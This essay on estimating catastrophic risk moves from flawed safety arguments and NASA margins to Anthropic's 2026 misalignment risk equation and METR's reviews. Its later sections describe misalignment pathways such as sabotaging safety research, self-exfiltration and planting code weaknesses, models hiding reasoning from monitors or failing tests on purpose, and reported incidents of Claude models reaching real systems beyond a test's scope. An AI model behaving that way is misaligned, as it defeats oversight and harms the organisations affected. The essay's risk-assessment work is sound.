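Let X mean that the disaster happens, and A that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the probability of a disaster is the sum of two cases that cannot both occur:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this rule to each case gives:

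P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The number in a risk report is P(X given A), the probability of disaster (X) if the report's argument is sound (A). P(not A) is the chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and P(A) is 1 minus that chance. P(X given not A) is the probability of disaster if the argument does have such a flaw. It may be far below 1, because a plant can be safe even when the proof of its safety is wrong.

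Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a hundred of a disaster. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total is 11 in a million, and 10 of the 11 come from the second term. If the disaster happened, the odds would be about ten to one that the report had been wrong. Even if the report's estimate were zero, the total risk would still be 10 in a million.

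### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in three places: the theory, the model built from it and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on a flawed theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars orbiter in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and the other team expected metric ones.

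If the calculations are independent of the theory and the model, the probability that the argument is sound is:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

With one chance in a thousand of failure at each stage, P(not A) is about three in a thousand. Retraction rates give some idea of whether such figures are realistic. A 2007 study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted, though they accept that physics may have fewer errors than medicine.

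Error rates are higher when they include minor mistakes. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes. An analyst who counts every such mistake as a failed argument also has to use a much lower P(X given not A), because most of these mistakes are harmless. Estimating P(not A) from minor errors and P(X given not A) from fatal ones would exaggerate the risk.

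Physicists calculated that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, had a chance below two in a billion per year of producing a dangerous particle of "strange matter". This hypothetical substance might convert the whole planet into more strange matter. Their argument had about thirty steps. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

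The accelerator had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The argument relied on the Earth having survived so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. Their corrected limit was one in a trillion per year, lower than the strange-matter figure. The case therefore supports taking P(not A) seriously, although the argument's reassuring conclusion still held after the correction.

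### A floor under the estimate

An added term and a multiplier can give the same result for one estimate and very different results for others. The table compares an added term, based on the reader's two probabilities from the first example, with a multiplier of 11. All figures are chances in a million.

| Calculated risk | Multiplied by 11 | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 10,000 |
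| 100 | 1,100 | 110 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 |

The added term hardly changes a large risk, but it keeps the total from falling below 10 in a million. A multiplier leaves a tiny risk tiny. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had analysed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. Multiplying this by a million gives 10⁻³⁴, which is still negligible. With the added term, the total would be about 10 in a million whether Mangano had said 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

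A judgment should enter the formula as a multiplier if it is about the plant and as an added term if it is about the analysis. Poor training and neglected maintenance make known accidents more likely, so they belong in a multiplier on the branches they affect. A multiplier fits because a company that gets rid of its chlorine will have no chlorine accidents, even if its operators are badly trained. An untested theory, a missing scenario or the lack of an independent review belongs in the added term, because the danger does not shrink when the calculated risk does. A safety team that raises a rating for general uncertainty is making this second kind of adjustment qualitatively.

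One company's failings can require both forms. At Longford, Esso's poor training made a mistake more likely, and the missing hazard study made it more likely that any risk analysis would omit the accident. These are separate effects, so including both is not double counting.

Analysts can reduce the added term by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. With the same one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster, the added term drops from 10 in a million to 0.01 in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments in this way. For example, even if black holes did not decay as expected, the survival of dense stars under long bombardment by cosmic rays would still be evidence that the black holes were harmless.

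Having several arguments helps much less if they share a weakness, just as having several barriers helps less if the same bad managers are responsible for all of them. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up one team to estimate the risk and another to look for ways the disaster could happen.

### NASA's margin for unknown risks

A NASA method for risks that analysts do not know about or do not take seriously enough uses a multiplier instead of an added term. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2016) estimates the size of the multiplier from the history of rockets and nuclear reactors.

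Benjamin and colleagues draw their main evidence from the Space Shuttle. In 1982, consultants used engineering judgment to put the chance of losing the crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin and colleagues, 2011) later estimated the risk of each past flight with a model that included the lessons of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. For the first flight, the chance of losing the crew was about 1 in 12. When Benjamin and colleagues removed what engineers had learned from the two accidents, the estimate fell to 1 in 42. By the 25th flight, on which *Challenger* broke up, the full risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found beforehand.

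Engineers already knew that cold could make the Shuttle's O-ring seals fail and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had succeeded. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, debris hits on the orbiter increased unexpectedly and the estimated risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 per cent.

The early hindsight estimates may be too high. If the risk had been 1 in 12 on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights before *Challenger* would have been only about 12 per cent. Engineers who revise a model after an accident can also give that accident too much weight and still miss dangers that have not yet caused one.

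Other rockets had a similar pattern of early failures. Across launch systems introduced from 1957 onwards, 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7 per cent of all launches. For most of these rockets nobody had calculated the known risk in advance, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred it from how the failure rate fell over time.

Their nuclear comparison is based on three accidents. The Reactor Safety Study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but three occurred in about 15,000, four times the predicted rate. With so few accidents, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12. The study was also about American reactors, but one of the accidents was at Chernobyl.

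NASA (2014) gives guidelines for choosing the multiplier in the second volume of its *System Safety Handbook*. The table summarises most of them.

| Conditions | Total risk ÷ known risk | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, and a stable failure rate | 1 | Several mature rockets |
| Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost, inclusive management, familiar technology | 2 | Delta |
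| Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and inclusive management | 3 | Shuttle, if it had had the improvements made after *Columbia* |
| The same pressure and technology, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety and a tendency towards hierarchy | 5 | Shuttle |
| Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety, a strict hierarchy and new technology | 10 | Molniya and Soyuz |

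The third and fourth rows are limited evidence that better management could cut the multiplier from 5 to 3, because the example for the third row is a hypothetical Shuttle and the improvements after *Columbia* included inspections in orbit as well as changes in management. The four rocket programmes in the table are also too few to separate the effects of time pressure, priorities, hierarchy and technology. The handbook describes its figures as an illustration of a method and allows other estimates. It also limits the figures to systems with a full risk analysis, so the multiplier cannot make up for hazards that analysts chose to ignore.

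NASA divides the highest total risk it will accept by the multiplier to set a limit on the calculated risk. If the total limit is 0.01 and the multiplier is 5, the calculated risk has to be 0.002 or less, which leaves 0.008 for risks the analysis missed. An analyst who also applied a management factor would probably count hierarchy and time pressure twice.

Suppose engineers add a backup pump that halves the known risk to 0.001. With the multiplier, the total falls from 0.01 to 0.005, as if the pump had also halved the unknown risks. If those risks stayed at 0.008, the total would be 0.009. Benjamin and colleagues defend the multiplier by noting that many safety measures reduce several risks at once. The inspections after *Columbia*, for example, could find damage from meteoroids as well as from foam. They accept that this reasoning fails when a measure addresses only one known scenario,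 as the backup pump does.

NASA's safety advisers wanted a margin of this kind for the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule. They warned in their report for 2014 that the actual risk could be much higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights. NASA (2026) reported that Artemis II had taken four astronauts around the Moon in Orion and brought them back safely. One safe return cannot show whether the advisers were right, because if the calculated risk were 1 per cent and the actual risk 5 per cent, the crew would still have had a 95 per cent chance of returning safely.

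### Guessing the chance of disaster

The added term is hard to estimate because nobody has a record of disasters that followed failed arguments. NASA's multiplier partly avoids this problem. Ord and colleagues admit they have very little idea of the value of P(X given not A) for the Large Hadron Collider. If the plausible values run from one in a million to one in ten, and P(not A) is one in a thousand, the added term could range from one in a billion to one in 10,000.

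Leaving the term out is the same as setting it to zero, which is also a guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risk from AI with the *Challenger* disaster, argues that decision-makers must work with rough expert judgments when they have nothing better. This is a good reason to include the term, but not to trust any particular value for it.

Analysts can avoid choosing a value for P(X given not A) by calculating how high it could be before the decision changed. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the added term must be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance that the safety argument is flawed is one in 10,000, P(X given not A) must be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume a value that low without further argument. A physicist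 could reply that they had not shown it to be higher, but the calculation at least identifies the claim the two sides need to argue about.

It can also help to ask what the estimate would be without the analysis. For a chlorine store, that might be the accident rate at similar stores. A new kind of physics experiment has no such record, so the guess is much less certain.

Some critics worry that adding the term would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. The risks do not cancel out when an experiment has a plausible way of causing harm, so in that case the term should count against going ahead.

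### Comparing designs

The term can also hide differences between designs. Suppose design A has a calculated risk of 1 in a million and design B has 0.1 in a million. Adding a term of 10 in a million to each brings the totals to about 11 and 10.1 in a million, so B's risk is only about 8 per cent lower than A's, instead of 90 per cent lower.

But B is still the safer design, and choosing it still prevents about 0.9 disasters per million uses. An engineer who weighs that benefit against B's extra cost gets almost the same answer with or without the term. With the term, B is no longer ten times safer, which is the right result if one flaw in the analysis could undermine both estimates. In that case, checking the analysis might reduce the risk more than improving the design.

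The allowance for unknown risks can differ between designs. Suppose NASA could choose between a rocket based on an old design, with a known risk of 0.004, and an entirely new one, with a known risk of 0.002. With a multiplier of 2 for the old design and 5 for the new one, the totals are 0.008 and 0.01, and the old rocket is safer. If the assessors gave the new design a multiplier of 3 instead, its total would be 0.006 and the new rocket would be safer. Because the multipliers can change which rocket is rated safer, the assessors should agree on them before they see the calculated risks.

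## Model alignment as a term in expected-harm equations

NASA could estimate its multipliers from decades of failed launches. Anthropic has no comparable record, so it justifies its ratings with tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. The August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat stronger successor that only Anthropic's staff can use.

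The report has three threat models: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wrote an equation only for misalignment. Anthropic is concerned that a model with wide access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, and so make a later catastrophe more likely.

### How the risk divides

Anthropic defines the risk as the expected unmitigated catastrophic harm from misaligned computations. Mowshowitz quotes the definition of misalignment in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter review. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. A hidden plan therefore counts as misaligned even if the model's answer looks harmless.

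Anthropic first splits the total into three terms:

R = R(covered) + R(other pathways) + R(engineered)

Covered risk, the first term, comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of eight pathways. A model could hold back effort on safety research in general or sabotage particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in code or in training data to help later misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside Anthropic without supervision. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments. The second term covers natural misalignment that causes harm in any other way, and the third covers misalignment that a person or another AI system introduced on purpose.

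Covered risk then has three parts of its own:

R(covered) = R(known) + R(unknown pervasive) + R(unknown context-dependent)

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think it likely exists. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so testers should notice it during training or evaluation. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough that testers could miss it. The two unknown parts include only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways.

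Finally, each part is a product of three factors:

R(part) = P × H × U

P is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the fraction of that harm that Anthropic's safeguards fail to prevent.

### Eight claims and their levels

Anthropic supports its rating with eight claims:

1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
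3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known and from context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient, so pathways missing from the list add little risk.
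8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

Claims 2 to 6 give the factors of covered risk their levels, which are all words.

| Part | Probability (P) | Expected harm (H) | Fraction unmitigated (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No level given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
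| Unknown context-dependent | Low in combination with H (Claim 4) | Low in combination with P (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

The pervasive row depends almost entirely on Claim 3. Anthropic gives no level for the harm that an AI model with widespread hidden misalignment could do, and is only somewhat confident that it could contain that harm. If the harm were at its worst, only the low probability would keep the expected harm small.

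Anthropic gives four arguments that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment, a set of tests of the model's behaviour, each support a rating of "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of how the company trained these particular models each support a rating of "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic doesn't give a rule for combining the four ratings into "very unlikely".

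The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) called the threat "sabotage" and arranged its first claims by type of evidence, beginning with prior expectations and the alignment assessment, instead of using a grid. The new grid makes gaps easier to find because readers can check which claim supports each factor.

### An identity without numbers

Mowshowitz describes the definition of risk and both decompositions of covered risk as accounting identities, which are true whatever the values are. He accepts them but doubts that they help, because nobody knows how to measure the parts. An identity cannot be evidence that a risk is low, so all the evidence has to come from the arguments for each level.

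The last factor in the identity, U, has to be the fraction of the total expected harm that gets past the safeguards, which can differ from the fraction that gets past in a typical case. Suppose that misalignment leads with equal probability to a small harm of 1, of which safeguards stop 90 per cent, or a large harm of 100, of which they stop only 10 per cent. The average harm is 50.5 and the average unmitigated fraction is 0.5, so multiplying them gives about 25. But the true expected unmitigated harm is (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 100)/2, or about 45. An assessor who judges safeguards by how they handle ordinary incidents will underestimate the unmitigated harm if the worst incidents are also the hardest to stop.

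Multiplying verbal levels also compounds their vagueness. The factor H is an amount of harm, so "low" could mean low compared with human extinction or low compared with a stolen password.

Claim 5 relies on a chain of four steps, which can fail often even if each step is likely to hold. For harms that Anthropic could reverse, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times, many of the attempts would happen where monitors look, monitors would catch at least one, and the company would then repair the damage. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all four hold only 66 per cent of the time. U would then be about a third, which few people would call low.

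The third step looks very strong if the attempts are independent. Monitors with a 5 per cent chance of catching any one attempt would have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching at least one of 100 (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). But if there is a 20 per cent chance that all 100 fall into the same blind spot, the chance of catching at least one falls below 80 per cent. Mowshowitz has a related concern that staff might see an early attempt at more serious misbehaviour without recognising it, because the company already sees and tolerates many minor kinds.

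### If Claim 1 fails

Several factors in the equation depend on Claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities and isn't itself a factor. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control it. Its evidence is that the models did poorly on tests of their ability to reason without writing out their steps, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions and choose when to misbehave.

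The claim matters because Anthropic often argues that it would have seen signs of serious misalignment if there were any. Finding no signs is good evidence only if they would have been visible. If testers would notice severe misalignment 95 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing cuts the odds of misalignment to a twentieth of what they were. If the model can hide its misalignment 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing cuts the odds by only a fifth.

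The four arguments for Claim 3 illustrate the effect on one factor, here with invented numbers. Suppose that the odds of unknown pervasive misalignment start at 1 to 10, that experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each divide them by 5, and that the two arguments about training each divide them by 2. The odds fall to 1 to 1,000. If the models have strong covert capabilities, the first two arguments could be worthless, because they depend on testers detecting any misalignment. The odds would then be 1 to 40, a probability of about 0.024.

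The next table applies the same idea to all three parts, again with invented numbers. A harm of 1 means one full catastrophe, and each cell shows P × H × U.

| Part | Claim 1 true | Claim 1 false |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 1 × 0.003 × 0.5 = 0.0015 |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001 | 0.024 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0043 |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0001 | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0050 |
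| Total | 0.0003 | 0.0108 |

Seven of the nine factors rise, and the total becomes 36 times as large. Most of the individual changes are modest. In the last row, for example, hidden misalignment becomes four times as likely. It also does two and a half times as much harm, because a model that can act in secret gets further, and safeguards miss five times as much of that harm.

An assessor who is 90 per cent sure of Claim 1 should average the two totals, weighted by probability: 0.9 × 0.0003 + 0.1 × 0.0108 ≈ 0.00135. This is four and a half times the figure for someone certain of the claim, and 80 per cent of it comes from the one-in-ten chance that the claim is false. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying would give only about 0.0007, because it ignores the factors' shared cause, as in the example of several barriers under the same bad managers.

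According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1. The first limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but is less impressed by the evidence, since a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose.

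Mowshowitz also objects to Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment exists and is still unknown, Anthropic's tests have failed to find it, so its safeguards have probably failed too. The fraction unmitigated therefore has to be estimated on the assumption that the tests have failed. In its defence, Anthropic claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely", but even this could be too optimistic if the tests and the safeguards use the same kind of monitoring.

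### Whether anyone would notice

Several incidents in 2026 tested the assumption that Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

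Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across those in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in them, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

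Mowshowitz argues that a company that noticed such events only after an incident at OpenAI prompted it to look back should be less sure that it would notice misalignment. The larger search partly answers this, because it makes it less likely that many similar incidents remain. But AI did much of the reading in both searches, so they may have the same blind spots. The fourth incident also went unnoticed for about seven months, with no sign that the model needed special skill at hiding. U can therefore be high even if Claim 1 is true, because nobody has checked the right transcripts.

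Another incident happened outside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge in a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI reported this on 4 August, ten days before the Risk Report came out, but in September Anthropic had still not assessed the transcripts. The Risk Report's level for harm from known misalignment therefore did not take them into account.

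These incidents nearly provide a base rate, but the rate depends heavily on the reference population. Nine runs in 43 is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 10 to 35 per cent. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one in 100 million. The first figure comes from a hacking test in which the model could reach real systems, while most of the transcripts behind the second involved no such opportunity. The two counts also use different definitions of an incident. Neither figure would be a sensible value of P for a model helping an Anthropic engineer with ordinary code.

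The case for Claim 1 will probably also weaken over time. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. Anthropic had found both abilities, among others, to be weak.

AISI's finding doesn't refute Claim 1, because it concerns what models can do on request, and a model that can conceal its reasoning may not be inclined to. A model can also get better at concealment without reaching the "strong" capabilities in the claim. But the finding does mean that a judgment about the models of July 2026 could soon be out of date. Anthropic lists a similar limitation: relevant abilities and propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way) might change suddenly as models get larger. If they did, P and U would rise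 together, so an analyst shouldn't carry the old levels over to a new model and adjust only its expected harm.

### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic meant the rating to apply to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and to some future models. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" again in February 2026 and raised the rating to "low" in August.

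SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become more uncertain in general, rather than raising the level of one particular factor.

This adjustment resembles the added term for the chance that an argument is wrong. The eight claims produce a rating, and doubt about the claims raises it. With the invented figures from the table, the claims might give a risk of 0.0003, and an allowance for flaws in the reasoning might add 0.001, for a total of 0.0013. If Anthropic improved its monitoring enough to halve every U, the calculated part would fall to 0.00015, but the total would fall only to 0.00115, or by about 12 per cent. If the adjustment were a multiplier, the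 total would halve.

The form of the adjustment therefore affects what Anthropic would have to do to return the risk to "very low". If the extra risk is an added term, better monitoring helps mainly by providing evidence about whether the claims are right, and independent tests of Claim 1 might reduce the total more than another layer of safeguards would.

The incidents are also evidence about the models. They could raise the expected harm from known misalignment, or the fraction of harm that safeguards miss, as well as the doubt about the whole argument. Anthropic can include all of these effects without double counting, as long as they are separate. But if it later raises the level of harm in Claim 2 because of the same break-ins, it should remove the part of the general allowance that already covered that harm.

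Mowshowitz points out that the total could not have been "very low" anyway, because Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low" and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than one of its terms. Anthropic could answer that "low" is used more loosely in Claim 8 than in the final rating, but readers have no definition of either. Mowshowitz thinks catastrophic harm is unlikely in the near term but leans towards an overall rating of "medium", and admits that without strict definitions the choice is partly a matter of feeling.

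One of Anthropic's February arguments turned out to have a serious gap. The Next Web reports that contractors had 133 million exchanges with Claude over eleven months while the filters against biological weapons were off. After discovering this, Anthropic raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The rating changed because Anthropic had been mistaken about its safeguards, so it could rise without the model becoming more dangerous.

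### METR's reviews

In another part of the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Its reviewers had seen non-public material as well as the published text. METR (2026) released both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences between them, and the finding was the same in both.

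METR's finding is evidence about whether Anthropic's argument was sound, but not about how likely a catastrophe is if the argument was flawed. Anthropic revised one verdict in the February report, and METR found the case for another inadequate. Two sections are a tiny sample, but they suggest that the earlier example's one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would be much too low for a company's risk report. The chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be lower than in that example, since neither of these flaws led to a known catastrophe.

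METR has been more positive about other reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), also about Claude Opus 4.6, found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

For the August report, METR reviewed the misalignment and automated research sections separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes in summary that METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

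Reviewers who see only the report can check whether the claims support the rating, but they are less able to check whether the claims are true. Similarly, a safety inspector who reads only a chlorine store's manual can't tell whether the operators follow it.

METR had much more access for the other section. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress relative to before AI began to speed up the work. Anthropic had reported, with less confidence than before, that its models were still below the threshold.

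METR therefore accepted the rating while doubting a statement that a reader might have taken as its basis. It could do both because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. The same verbal rating can thus rest on very different arguments, and two groups can agree that a risk is "low" even when one of them thinks the warning threshold has already been crossed.

### The best-aligned model with the greatest risk

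Even an undisputed judgment of a model's alignment would not be enough to calculate its risk. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview both as its best-aligned model so far and as the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The model was far more capable than its predecessors. According to SiliconANGLE, it was the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically.

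A model can be better aligned than an older one and still pose more risk. Alignment is mainly about how often a model tends to misbehave, but risk also depends on how much work people give the model, what it can reach and how much damage it can do. Suppose an older model takes a misaligned action in one task out of 10,000, and staff give it 100,000 tasks a month. That results in ten misaligned actions a month. A new model takes a misaligned action in only one task out of 40,000, but it is so useful that staff give it a million tasks a month, which results in 25.

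Suppose the new model also works with more sensitive systems, which makes each of these actions three times as harmful on average, and its skill doubles the fraction of the harm that safeguards miss. Its total risk is then 2.5 × 3 × 2 = 15 times that of the older model, although it is four times as well aligned on each task. An analyst who multiplied the older model's risk by an alignment score of one quarter would underestimate the new model's risk by a factor of 60.

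An alignment score could scale the total risk if everything else stayed the same. For example, Anthropic might train two versions of one model with equal abilities, give them the same tasks and access, and watch them with the same monitors. If one version misbehaved in the same ways but half as often, it would pose half the risk. New models rarely meet these conditions, because companies release them mainly for their greater abilities.

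Greater ability can also make a model's alignment score less reliable. Suppose an aligned model always passes an alignment test, and a misaligned model of limited ability passes 5 per cent of the time. A pass then divides the odds of misalignment by 20. If a more capable misaligned model recognises the test and passes half the time, a pass divides the odds only by 2. Developers could therefore have more doubt about a more capable model's alignment even if it scores better than its predecessor.

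Training can weaken the score in another way. Mowshowitz worries that a company that knows what it will measure may train its models to do well on those measures, even without intending to. The Risk Report includes a review by Claude itself, which raises the same concern. Readers who doubt the model's honesty have the same reason to doubt its review, so the review is an odd source of reassurance.

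Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April assessment of Mythos Preview, examined abilities such as opaque reasoning, secret keeping and acting carefully and decisively, rather than relying on one score. Anthropic also assessed alignment separately from monitoring and security before it turned to the individual pathways. In the later equation, good alignment would lower P, greater ability and access would raise H, and better concealment would raise U.

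### Means, motive and opportunity

METR makes a similar separation in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers the risk that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) would intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had to approve the use of non-public evidence.

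METR grouped its six main findings under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation: means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (why they might try), and opportunity (whether circumstances inside the company would let them). For Mythos Preview, good alignment would be evidence of a weaker motive, but its skills gave it greater means and its wider use could give it more opportunity.

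METR's headings correspond only roughly to the factors in Anthropic's equation. Motive is closest to P, means affect H, and opportunity affects U. But METR doesn't first divide misalignment into known and unknown, or into pervasive and context-dependent. Mowshowitz thinks the distinction between pervasive and context-dependent does little to separate dangerous misalignment from less dangerous kinds. A model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it, or when it has a great deal to gain, and it might be more dangerous than a model that misbehaved everywhere. Under METR's headings, an assessor would ask about such a model's motive and opportunity in that situation and would not have to decide how broad its misalignment was.

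Anthropic's equation usefully includes a term for harms that nobody has thought of. The support for that term is weak, because Claim 7 depends on the company's own search for pathways and its answers to the eight it found. Mowshowitz compares this with testing a method on examples that its developers had already prepared for. A better test would ask outsiders for new pathways and count how many the existing safeguards would stop. But METR's report covered only intentional harm inside AI companies, so it would leave out most of what Claim 7 is meant to cover, as well as cases where a model interferes with a government's decisions.

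Means, motive and opportunity are no more independent than the factors in the equation. A model that is good at concealment has greater means and more opportunity, and it can also hide evidence of its motive. An assessor who multiplied three separate scores would repeat the error of averaging each factor before multiplying. The three headings are more useful for tracking what has changed. If a company switches off a monitor, the agents' opportunity grows at once, even though their abilities and aims have not changed.

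## Numerical AI risk models and company safety scores

Anthropic and METR state their conclusions about AI risk in words, while SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has tried to express some similar risks in dollars per year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to criminals and spies who use AI for hacking.

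### Six steps to a dollar figure

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

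For hacking, a scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. This gives more than 500 possible combinations, from which the researchers chose nine. They range from amateurs who redirect a company's invoices to states that steal secrets. The formula is the same for all nine:

R = N × A × P × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage if it does. N and A are separate because AI could attract new criminals or let existing ones work faster.

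Murray and colleagues calculate P by multiplying the probabilities of each step in an attack, given that the step before it succeeded. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what hackers do. They usually leave out a step if another step's probability already accounts for the chance that it fails. For example, hiding from antivirus software affects whether the attacker's program runs, so a separate step for hiding would count the same obstacle twice.

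### A ransomware gang without AI

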